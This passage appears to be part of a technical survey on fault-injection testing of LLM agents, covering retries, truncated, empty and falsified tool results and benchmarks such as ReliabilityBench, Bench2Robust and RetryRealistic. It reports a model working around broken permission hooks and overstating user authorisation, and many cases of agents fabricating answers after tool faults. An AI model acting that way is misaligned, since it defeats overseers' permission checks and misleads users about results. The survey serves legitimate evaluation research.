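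*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before allowing a retry. This handles lost replies, but Li's proof shows that it cannot fully handle requests still in progress. Li had much more success changing the services. When every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of faulted runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But preventing duplicates does not tell the agent whether an action took effect. When Xu switched off the step that consults the target system after a crash, no action ran twice, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 trials where the crash followed the action.

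### Retries that succeed by luck

A test that simulates only timeouts in which the action never ran rewards agents that always resend. Li avoids this by running two versions of the same task with identical timeout messages, one in which the action ran and one in which it didn't. An agent that always resends passes only the second version.

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) judge the decision whether to retry separately from its result. They count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence rules out both that the action has already completed and that it could still complete. They then replay each decision in all three hidden situations.

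GPT-5.6 Luna, working without extended reasoning on four software tasks, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also displayed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in 10 decisions, sent the invalid one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. All 11 unjustified retries still ended well when the original action had never run, so a test with only that situation would have counted them as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the valid key every time. The result covers only one model and a few phrasings, but it shows how much a score can depend on luck when a test has a single hidden outcome.

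### Slow replies and hangs

A slow reply differs from a timeout because the right data eventually arrives. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) reports a pilot with five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and three OpenAI models: GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3. All 45 runs with slow replies ended correctly. The harness waited for the replies, and the delays stayed within the 60-second limit for a run. The model does nothing while it waits, so a delay tests its judgement only if the model can see the time and has a deadline or a faster alternative.

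When the tool never replied, 28 of 45 runs exceeded the limit. These hangs also tested the harness, since the model cannot try another approach until the harness stops waiting. In the 15 runs that produced correct answers, the agent solved the task without calling the blocked tool, so these were not recoveries. To test the model's response to a hang, an evaluator should have the harness abandon the call and send the model a timeout message.

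Tools that refused the connection immediately did less harm. The agent was still correct in 31 of 45 runs, often because it could do the arithmetic itself. In one task, the agent had to work out how many years ago the discoverer of gravity had made his discovery. When the date tool was unavailable, the older models received a clear error but still assumed that the year was 2023.

### ReliabilityBench

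*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines tool faults with repeated runs and reworded tasks. Gupta defines a reliability surface, *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), as the average probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task when the evaluator rewords the task to degree *ε* and injects faults at intensity *λ*. If an agent succeeded in 90% of single runs and the runs were independent, its score for *k* = 2 would be 81%. The surface can show whether rewording and faults do more damage together than apart, which separate tests would miss.

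Fault intensity comes in three profiles:

| Profile | Calls with a fault | Mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.5% | 40% timeouts, 30% slow replies, 30% empty results |
| Medium | 17.5% | 25% timeouts, 25% temporary rate limits, 20% partial responses, 15% schema drift, 15% outdated data |
| Heavy | 27.5% | 20% schema drift, 20% cascading failures, 15% each of timeouts, dropped connections, permanent rate limits and partial responses |

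The profiles change both the mix of faults and their rate. A lower score under the heavy profile could therefore come from more faults or from worse ones. An evaluator can separate these effects by keeping the mix fixed while raising the rate.

Gupta ran only the fault-free and medium settings, with two runs per task and three degrees of rewording, so the measured surface has six points. The 20 tasks covered calendars, travel, customer support and shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both several generations old, performed about equally well. Gemini scored 96.9% with the original wording and no faults, and 84.0% with the strongest rewording and medium faults.

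The comparison of fault types used 80 runs per condition. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and reports that some agents abandoned the task instead of waiting. The conclusion may be right, but agents had only four fewer successes with rate limits than with timeouts. If the two faults were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

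The study also compares a ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, with a Reflexion agent, which also writes a reflection on its failures before continuing. The ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). The Reflexion agent recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made more extra tool calls per fault. Gupta suggests that reflection complicates cases where a simple retry would do. These numbers are also too small to settle the matter, and the test favours the ReAct agent because the injection layer returns a timeout without running the tool, so repeating the call is always safe. Reflection might be an advantage in a test where half the timed-out actions had gone through.

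### Bench2Robust

Chen and colleagues add faults to existing customer-service and function-calling benchmarks. Each tool call has a 60% chance of returning its normal result, a 26% chance of one of six loud faults (timeouts, rate limits, server errors, refused authorisation, malformed responses and schema drift), and a 14% chance of one of three silent faults (missing data, outdated values and plausible wrong values). A run can contain at most five of these random faults, and no tool can have more than two in a row.

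At a clean rate of 60% per call, a run of ten calls has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of avoiding every fault, compared with about 60% at a 95% clean rate. Chen and colleagues call the 60% setting a severe stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of how often real services fail. When they varied the rate, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed about 64% of the held-out retail tasks with no injected faults, 53% at a 95% clean rate and 22% at a 60% clean rate.

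Injected faults lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Stronger models were also affected. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, fell from 91% to 71% on telecom support tasks. The results are convincing evidence that faults lower scores across models and tasks, but the size of the drop depends on the chosen fault rate.

Qwen3-4B's success rate was 6% with server errors, 12% with timeouts and 15% with rate limits, compared with 29% with outdated values and 34% with plausible wrong ones. But Gupta's agents succeeded in nearly 99% of runs with timeouts. The models, tasks and fault rates all differ, so neither figure shows how agents in general handle timeouts. Runs in Bench2Robust also mix faults, so a run with a timeout probably has another fault as well.

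Chen and colleagues added notes to the prompt listing past recovery rates, alternative tools and rules for retrying, which helped agents with loud faults but not silent ones. Overall success under faults rose from 20% to 37%. Success rose by 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, but fell by 4.6 points for plausible wrong values, where such advice is of little use if the agent does not notice the error.

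In Chen and colleagues' tests, as in ReliabilityBench, a call that times out never runs. They acknowledge that this simplification removes the risk of duplicated actions, so their scores don't measure whether an agent would repeat a refund.

### When the right answer is to stop

Random faults make a score depend partly on luck, so Bench2Robust also fixes in advance which responses to a fault can work. In one scenario, the original tool stays usable and retrying can succeed. In another, a tool is blocked for the whole run and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the third, every path to the answer is blocked and the agent should escalate to a person.

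Chen and colleagues used the last scenario, impossible tasks, only in training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. The agent's escalation rate during training rose from 24% to 33% after they introduced these tasks, but that figure includes both justified and premature escalations. An evaluator could score the scenario by requiring the agent to try the available routes and then name the obstacle. The test would also have to include solvable tasks, or an agent that always gave up would get full marks.

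AI laboratories test a related kind of honesty before they release a model. According to the guide *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model for "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have a tool that nobody had provided. Unlike in tests that inject a withdrawn tool, no error message arrives, so the model has to notice that the tool is missing from its list. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had completed a task. That comparison covers false claims from any cause, so it does not show how often the model admits that a tool has failed.

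While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around broken permission hooks, the code that checks whether the model may take an action. In some cases the model overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic says such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A fault-injection test that scored only whether the model finished the task would count such a workaround as a recovery.

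## Injecting malformed, truncated and empty results

Malformed, truncated and empty results usually come without an error message, and some are much harder to spot than others. Broken JSON is obvious, but a list of 20 orders looks the same whether the customer placed 20 or 200, and an empty list may mean that the customer has no orders or that the lookup failed.

### Building the three faults

Suppose the shop's `list_orders` tool returns a customer's six orders and a count. These functions damage the reply in three ways:

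```
malformed(real):
    return the first 60% of the characters in real

truncated(real):
    data = parse(real)
    data.orders = first half of data.orders
    data.count = length(data.orders)
    return write_json(data)

empty(real):
    data = parse(real)
    data.orders = []
    data.count = 0
    return write_json(data)
```

`malformed` cuts the text, so the reply ends with unclosed brackets. `truncated` removes whole orders and writes the rest as valid JSON, so nothing looks broken. The code also updates the count, because an agent that read "count: 6" above three orders would have a much easier test. The evaluator also has to decide whether to update any field that points to a next page.

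A result is also malformed if it has the wrong format or data types. A web server that cannot reach the order service often sends an HTML page headed "502 Bad Gateway", and a badly written tool may pass this page on as a success. An agent that reads the page learns about the error from the heading. A login page, which some services return when a session has expired, is harder to interpret because it may not mention an error. MCP-Injector, the proxy that Iannillo and colleagues built, can inject a fault that changes data types, for example from text to a whole number. If the order number "04417" becomes 4417, the agent's next lookup may fail.

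The harness may rewrite the damaged result before the model reads it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists common practices, such as replacing an empty result with "(completed with no output)", or saving an oversized result to a file and giving the model a preview and the file's location.

### Results that are visibly broken

Malformed results are a small share of the failures that people report. Iannillo and colleagues classified 14,829 failures from discussions of public MCP servers and found 10,393 explicit errors but only 584 replies with the wrong structure or types.

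The harness can also break a result after the tool has returned it correctly, and a report about the tool might never show this damage. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found this in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Their harness shortened long results by keeping a fixed number of characters from the start. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut result became invalid JSON. Which data survived depended on its position. In the cut results, one field near the end reached the model in 4.7% of calls, and another field in 99.3%. Two of the seven agent frameworks they examined also cut by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of anything longer than 20,000 characters.

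The cut did not always lower the agent's accuracy. In a controlled test, the agent named the process at fault in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. It could still find the process after the cut because the process was so active that it also appeared at the top of other tables. But the agent needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53, and 76 when the researchers reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the most useful list. On a production recording where the agent had no second way to find the process, it succeeded in 0 of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 without. There were too few runs to settle the matter, but the pattern is plausible. An evaluator who recorded only success rates would miss the extra tool calls in the first test.

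Models also differ in how they handle a meaningless tool result. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) returned a success code with the message "errorcode_x74" and no data. Two Llama models tended to call the tool repeatedly, often until the run hit its limit, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often took the message to mean that no relevant data existed. Singh excluded the runs that hit the limit from the analysis. An evaluator would do better to count them as a separate outcome, because a deployed agent that gets stuck in a loop has also failed.

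Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared several kinds of unusable result. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single facts from fictional company systems, such as an account balance. Each result carried either an error status or the status "ok", and repeating the call never helped. The table shows how often the model asserted a value the result could not support, or gave a false reason for withholding one, in 86 trials of each kind:

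| Result | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3 |
| Value replaced by garbage, such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired value | 18.6 |
| Required field missing | 14.0 |
| Empty | 8.1 |
| Cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| Server error or timeout | 0.0 |

The high figures at the top need careful interpretation because Sethi and colleagues counted answers such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" as fabrications. The agent should have reported the fault, but a customer can see that something is wrong with that answer, whereas an invented balance of $4,182.30 would look plausible.

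### Lists cut short without notice

Truncation did almost no harm in that test because it removed the one value the user had asked for, so the model could detect that it was missing. A shortened list is more dangerous because the model can still produce an answer from the remaining data.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a real case in which a historical archive's search tool fetched at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". For the year 1920, the archive held 4,772. Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro either the original wording or a version that stated the full number of matches and warned that the list was incomplete. The models made an unsupported claim about the whole archive in 62% of answers with the original wording and in none with the new wording.

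The new wording also included instructions on how to handle the result, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the missing facts. The agents also had no chance to search again. Nothing in the original output showed that documents were missing, so the 62% measures how often models claimed more than they knew, not how often they overlooked a clue. Jeffries graded this fairly by accepting "the search returned 20 documents", which was true, and rejecting "the archive contains 20 documents".

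When an evaluator truncates a result and tells the agent so, the test measures whether the agent looks for the missing data. In logs that Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) collected from coding agents for *Agents Don't Paginate*, no agent asked for the second part of an oversized result, though some agents did in two other sets of logs. Agents can also look for missing data by narrowing their search. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 recorded runs of two open-weight models on coding tasks and found 518 truncation notices. When the notice included a suggestion for how to continue, 76.9% of the agents' next actions narrowed the query, compared with 44.0% when it only marked the cut. No agent repeated the same command. A test that counted only requests for the next page as recovery would therefore miss many of the agents' attempts to find the missing data.

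These were ordinary runs, not an experiment, so the difference between the two kinds of notice may have other causes. They also don't show whether the narrower queries found the missing content.

### When an empty result is a fair test

An empty list may be a correct result. If the agent has no other source and no reason to expect any orders, "I found no orders under that name" is the best answer it can give, and marking it wrong would penalise the agent for missing a fault it could not have detected.

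Singh classed 56.6% of the 396 valid answers as fabrication, but this should not be read as a rate of invented facts, because the definition includes "no transactions found" when the agent presents it as a verified result. In two of the examples, the agent received an empty field. One agent answered that there was "no profile data available" for a user, and Singh counted this as fabrication. The other wrote that it could not retrieve the profile and that the data might not be available, and Singh counted this as honest. The second answer is better because it leaves open the possibility of a fault, but the difference is in the phrasing.

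Li and colleagues' live API tests show that the caution is still worth testing. When a service returned no rows because it did not recognise the search term, agents told the user that no such records existed in 41% of runs (28% without any qualification) and invented a figure in 12%. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers" work at US companies after its search returned nothing. The few agents that tried other search terms never found one that worked.

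Li and colleagues recommend repeating the query without the filter, which suggests a fair test. Suppose the agent searches for a customer's shipped orders and the injection layer returns an empty list. The agent can discover the fault if a search for all the customer's orders still works and includes a shipped one. The evaluator can also leave a redundant tool working to supply the missing data, as *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) does when it returns an empty result from one tool. Or the agent may already have seen the order in an earlier step. Mazumder and Lia require agents to treat an empty result as missing data, not as a negative finding, which is reasonable when the task contains such a clue.

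The test should also include searches that correctly find nothing, since an agent that distrusted every empty result would otherwise get full marks. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran each question twice, once with the relevant Wikipedia passages in the search index and once without them. An ordinary search tool returns its closest matches even when none is relevant. The researchers compared this with several ways of reporting that the search had found nothing. The table shows how often two models admitted that they did not know the answer, on 257 questions whose answers were missing from the index:

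| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| An empty list | 85.6 | 25.3 |
| The bare code "NULL_RESULT" | 83.3 | 25.3 |
| The code and an explanation | 90.7 | 34.2 |
| The same, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 94.9 | 69.6 |

An empty list was already a strong signal for Qwen3-8B, while Haiku mostly needed the accompanying advice. Adding a helpful sentence to an empty result therefore makes the test easier.

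Stronger models behaved differently again. When the tool returned a message that it had found nothing, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 replied that they did not know in fewer than 5% of cases. They answered from memory instead, and were often right (about 46% of these questions for Opus 5.5). This makes general knowledge a poor subject for such a test. Fictional records avoid the problem because a model cannot have memorized the balance of an invented account.

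### RetryRealistic

Kaynar and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of these faults with loud ones. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives the agent eight tools: four for reading, writing, listing and finding files, and one each for shell commands, database queries, web requests and arithmetic. It has 30 tasks, which require a minimum of two to seven tool calls depending on the task. Each task has a known answer and another route to it if the first fails. The researchers chose a target call for each task and injected the fault the first time the agent made that call.

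Four agents attempted every task with each fault that suited it, three times over, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the truth and assigned one of three outcomes. A correct answer could come by any valid route. A fabrication asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Figures are percentages of faulted runs:

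| Model | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |
| All four | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku recovered about equally often, but when they did not reach the right answer, Haiku fabricated an answer about half the time and DeepSeek-V4 did so about one time in six.

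The same runs sorted by fault, again in per cent, look like this:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Refused permission | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Failed script | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
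| File or record not found | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Locked database | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Truncation led to more than twice as much fabrication as any other fault. The true effect may be larger, because in some truncation runs the agent received intact data. If none of the fabrications came from those runs, the rate among the others would be about 56%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its truncation runs. These account for about 22 of its 29 fabrications across all nine faults.

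In one task, the agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. It added the returned numbers correctly but wrongly claimed to have counted every row. Rechecking the sum or comparing the answer with the tool's output would not have exposed the error, so the study's automatic monitor helped least with truncation. To find the error, the agent would have had to check how many rows the table contained, preferably through a different tool.

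Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how agents fail depends more on the type of fault than on the model. By their calculation, though, the fault explains only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%. The conclusion also depends heavily on truncation. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6% to 16%, a narrower spread than the four models' overall rates, which range from 5.5% to 26%.

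They also group malformed output with truncation as faults that return partial data and so encourage fabrication. The table gives little support for this. Malformed output led to fabrication in 16.4% of runs, barely more than timeouts (14.7%) or refused permission (15.3%). These agents seem to have treated visibly broken data much as they treated an error message. However, the faults applied to different sets of tasks, so small differences between rows may come from the tasks.

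### Changing only the content

A second experiment removed that problem. Kaynar and colleagues took 27 tasks and struck the same call each time, with the same persistence, but varied what the agent received. It was either a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. Each row covers all four models (figures in per cent):

| Content | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
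|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Denial | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate rose from 0% to 25% when it received partial data instead of a denial, which is good evidence that the content of the tool result itself matters. Llama 3.1 8B, however, fabricated nearly as often after a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%), so clear notice of a failure does not prevent fabrication in every model.

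Empty results were much closer to denials than to partial data. The gap between 19.8% and 16.0% is about 12 runs out of 324, which could easily be chance. An empty result gave the agent nothing to add up, so it had a reason to keep looking, and these tasks offered another route to the data. This finding might not hold for a question such as "Does this customer have any unpaid orders?", where an empty list looks like an answer.

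The rate of honest failure hardly changed. A denial mostly replaced fabrications with correct answers, presumably because agents that knew the data was missing found it elsewhere. In the main experiment, refused permission led mostly to honest failure, but in that experiment the operating system locked the file for every tool. Whether agents recover from a loud fault or admit failure seems to depend largely on whether they can still get the data another way.

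### Do agents accept partial data at first contact?

Kaynar and colleagues call their explanation "silent ingestion". They argue that the agent accepts the damaged data when it first arrives, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. The rival explanation is that agents fabricate under pressure, after repeated attempts have failed and the step limit is approaching. To compare the two, the researchers counted how often agents repeated a visibly failing call under persistent faults:

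| Repeats | Correct (%) | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 45.1 | 20.7 | 34.3 | 1,322 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 69.0 | 84 |
| 3 or more | 10.9 | 7.0 | 82.2 | 129 |

If pressure caused fabrication, the rate should rise with the number of repeats. It falls instead, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

The table is weaker evidence for silent ingestion. Truncated and malformed results never visibly fail, so runs with either fault belong in the top row however often the agent repeated the call. These two faults account for about 177 of the 274 fabrications in that row. Without them, its fabrication rate would be about 14%. The rate still falls with more repeats, but less steeply, and the lower rows contain few runs.

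For truncated and malformed data, the researchers therefore counted how often the agent repeated the damaged call. In 554 of the 609 runs where one of these faults fired, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. This fits their explanation, but a low count does not prove that the agent accepted the data. An agent that noticed the damage and switched to another tool would also have a count of zero, and one that repeated the call once may have done so because it was suspicious.

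Repeating the call would not have helped much anyway, because both faults were persistent and every repeat returned damaged data. Only 55 runs had more than one repeat, which the researchers acknowledge is too few to show whether repeating makes a difference. Fabrication increased in a version of the experiment without step-by-step reasoning, which further supports silent ingestion.

### Letting agents repair the permissions

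The main experiment stopped agents from unlocking files themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this restriction on the same 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9% (from about 7 to 59 of 72 runs). Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 0% to 4.2%, so removing the restriction did little for a model that could not work out how to unlock the files.

In the trial, DeepSeek-V4 could solve most of these tasks once it had a way to act on the error message, so many of the honest failures when permission was refused came from the rules of the test. An evaluator who wants to allow repairs should state in the task that the agent may change permissions, and include some files that it must leave locked.

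## Injecting plausible wrong values

A tool result containing a plausible wrong value, such as the shop's total of $48.50 for an $84.50 order, is complete and correctly formatted, unlike a truncated or empty result.

### Seven recipes

Suppose order 4417 cost $84.50 and arrived yesterday, and the same customer has another order, 4432, for $61.00. An evaluator could falsify the tool's results in any of these ways:

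| Recipe | True result | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a digit | 84.50 | 81.50 |
| Shift the magnitude | 84.50 | 845.00 |
| Flip the sign | 84.50 | −84.50 |
| Move the number by a set percentage (here 20%) | 84.50 | 101.40 |
| Drop a list item | Orders 4417 and 4432 | Order 4417 |
| Swap a field | 4417: $84.50; 4432: $61.00 | 4417: $61.00; 4432: $84.50 |
| Return an outdated status | "Delivered" | "In transit" |

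Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, broke a calculator by replacing digits, shifting magnitudes and flipping signs, so that 25 became 21, 205 or −25. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, give an exact rule for moving a number by a percentage *p*:

```
r = 1 + p/100
false value = s × true value × r     (upward error)
false value = s × true value ÷ r     (downward error)
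```

Here *s* is 1 to keep the sign or −1 to reverse it. For believable errors, *p* is drawn between 1 and 100, so the number at most doubles or halves. For gross errors, *p* is drawn between 101 and 10,000. With *p* = 20, $84.50 becomes $101.40 or $70.42, and with *p* = 1,000 it becomes $929.50 or $7.68. Dividing by *r*, instead of subtracting *p* per cent, prevents a large downward error from accidentally making the total negative.

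The injection layer multiplies every number the agent's code prints by the same factor on every call. Rerunning a calculation therefore gives the same wrong answer, but an agent that printed the number 1 would see the fault at once.

A missing list item is easier to notice when the list has an expected length. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a tool result that listed only 8 as a solution to *x*² − 11*x* + 24 = 0, whose solutions are 3 and 8. When the harness asked the model to check its work, it noticed the omission because a quadratic equation typically has two solutions. A customer's order list can be any length, so a missing order is harder to notice.

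A program that checks whether each number falls within the normal range would not catch the swapped orders above, because both totals are genuine. In another example of swapped fields, from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), an agent asks which store had the highest revenue and receives a plausible amount attached to the wrong store. An outdated status, which was also once true, may agree with everything else the agent has read. A date may be the only clue that the status is outdated, so the evaluator has to decide whether to change the date as well.

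However the false value is produced, it must change the outcome of the task. Sun and colleagues call a tool error critical only if the result differs from the truth by more than a threshold, ε, enough to make the final answer worse. If the customer asks whether the order cost more than $50, changing $84.50 to $81.50 is not a useful test because the correct answer is still yes.

### Believable and absurd values

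Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of falsehood in web searches. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, they inserted one of these:

- Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor;
- "11", the correct answer to an unrelated question;
- "Teslan Fengrave", a name they had invented.

A language model rewrote the search results so that the false answer fit the surrounding text. Across 14 models and 418 questions, agents adopted believable false answers in 68.0% of the runs in which they received them, invented ones in 36.9% and unrelated ones in 12.6%.

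The invented name has the right type, which probably explains why it did better than "11". Scholz also fits what a model may remember about German politics. So a false value is believable if it has the right type, falls in a normal range and does not clash with what the reader knows. The third category mixes invented names with impossible numbers, such as the year 54543, which were used for questions with numerical answers.

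Absurd and believable wrong values both arrive without an error message, but they test different abilities. An absurd value tests whether the agent reads its results critically at all. An agent can reject "11" as the name of a chancellor without knowing who the chancellor is. "Olaf Scholz" is a plausible answer, so the agent needs a second source or reliable knowledge of its own to reject it. An agent that repeats "11" has plainly made a mistake, but one that repeats "Olaf Scholz" may have had no evidence against it.

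When the injected value was a number, a wrong sign led agents to reject it more often than a large error did. In an arithmetic test with a code executor, a tool that runs the agent's programs, agents adopted 35.5% of moderately wrong results and 24.5% of results that were off by a factor of two to about a hundred. Among the moderate errors, they adopted 56.3% of those that kept the sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. The signs of the operands determine the sign of a product, so checking it doesn't require doing the multiplication. Agents also adopted wrong results more often when the right answer was harder to work out. With the sign intact, they adopted 20.5% of wrong additions and 64.4% of wrong multiplications.

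### The broken calculator

When Sun and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, most work on tool errors assumed that a tool would return a correct result if it received correct input, and would send an error message if something went wrong. Their broken calculator did neither. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The numbers went up to 20, 100 or 1,000, depending on the difficulty. Five models of the time solved the equations alone, with a correct calculator and with the broken one (figures in per cent):

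| Model | Best score without a tool | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Change from no tool, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | −62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | −13.7 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | −47.3 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | −20.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | −6.6 |

The paper's text gives the largest fall as Command-R's 47 points, but the detailed results show that GPT-3.5 fell by almost 63. Models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

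The comparison exaggerates the harm because the prompts differed. The best scores without a tool came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and, for four of the models, included worked examples, while the broken-calculator scores came from a plainer prompt. When the broken-calculator prompt also asked for reasoning and included examples, GPT-3.5 got 87% right, and only the two Command models stayed below their best score without a tool. Command-R's score fell to 11%. So some of these models could do the arithmetic and overrule the tool, but only when the prompt led them to work through the problem.

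The set-up was also simpler than an agent loop, because the calculator's result was already in the prompt and the model could not call the tool again. Later evidence suggests that this matters. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, six newer models adopted a wrong result in 40.2% of runs when it came from a code executor they had called, but in only 1.8% when a user's message contained the same number. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who wants to know how an agent treats its tools should send the false value through a real tool call.

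### Spotting an error without fixing it

Sun and colleagues then made the task easier by mixing the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones and asking the models only to accept or reject each. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly, Command-R+ 83%, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. Guessing or rejecting everything would score 50%. GPT-3.5 evidently recognised many errors that it would have repeated if asked for the answer. The three stronger models also rejected most of the wrong results for equations they could not solve themselves. This makes sense, since ruling out one answer takes less work than finding the right one.

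Sun and colleagues found that the number of characters by which a wrong result differed from the true one predicted rejection well, while the numerical size of the error did not. The two measures often rank errors differently. Changing 123 to 119 alters two characters and moves the number by 4, while changing it to −123 adds one character and moves it by 246. The researchers relate this to other work suggesting that language models rely more on memorised strings of digits than on arithmetic.

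That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were best at catching flipped signs, which change only one character. Other models were best at catching shifted magnitudes or a wrong last digit. All five rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above one million. Changing every number by 20% therefore doesn't make every error equally hard to catch, so evaluators should record the number of changed characters and the size of the correct answer along with the percentage.

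### Errors from a robot's own tools

Sun and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors. In ALFRED, a simulator in which a robot does household chores, a detector identifies the objects in view and a planner chooses the robot's next action. Both make mistakes without warning. If the detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, the planner bases the next action on the wrong object.

The researchers showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the robot's camera image, its task, its progress and one program's output, and asked them whether to accept that output. They used 490 outputs from the planner and 214 from the detector. With the best of several prompts, some of which warned of possible mistakes, the models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o scored 43 on the planner's outputs.

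Judging whether the robot could move forward was harder than judging whether it could pick something up, because a clear path depends entirely on the spatial layout, while an object itself gives clues about what the robot can do with it. With the detector, the models mainly erred by rejecting usable outputs, including many whose mistakes did not affect the task and most of those with no mistakes. In the calculator test, the smaller models had mostly made the opposite error of accepting wrong outputs. If the detector test had contained only wrong outputs, the models' judgements would have looked much better than they were.

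### Loud faults and bad data in AgentCheck

Mazumder and Lia compared how the same agents handle failed calls and bad data. Their AgentCheck suite has 12 fault types with ten scenarios each. For the eight types that involve failed calls or bad data, the table shows how many of the ten scenarios each agent passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice, with and without a ReAct harness.

| Fault | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 mini | Mean |
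|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Server error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Refused permission | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Schema drift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Outdated value | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Contradictory values | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Empty result | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |

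Together, the agents passed 184 of 200 scenarios with failed calls and 95 of 200 with bad data. In one bad-data scenario, the user asks for the most recent figure for India's population, and the tool returns the 2011 census count of about 1.21 billion, with the year included, instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented the census count as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added the 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with the 2024 figure.

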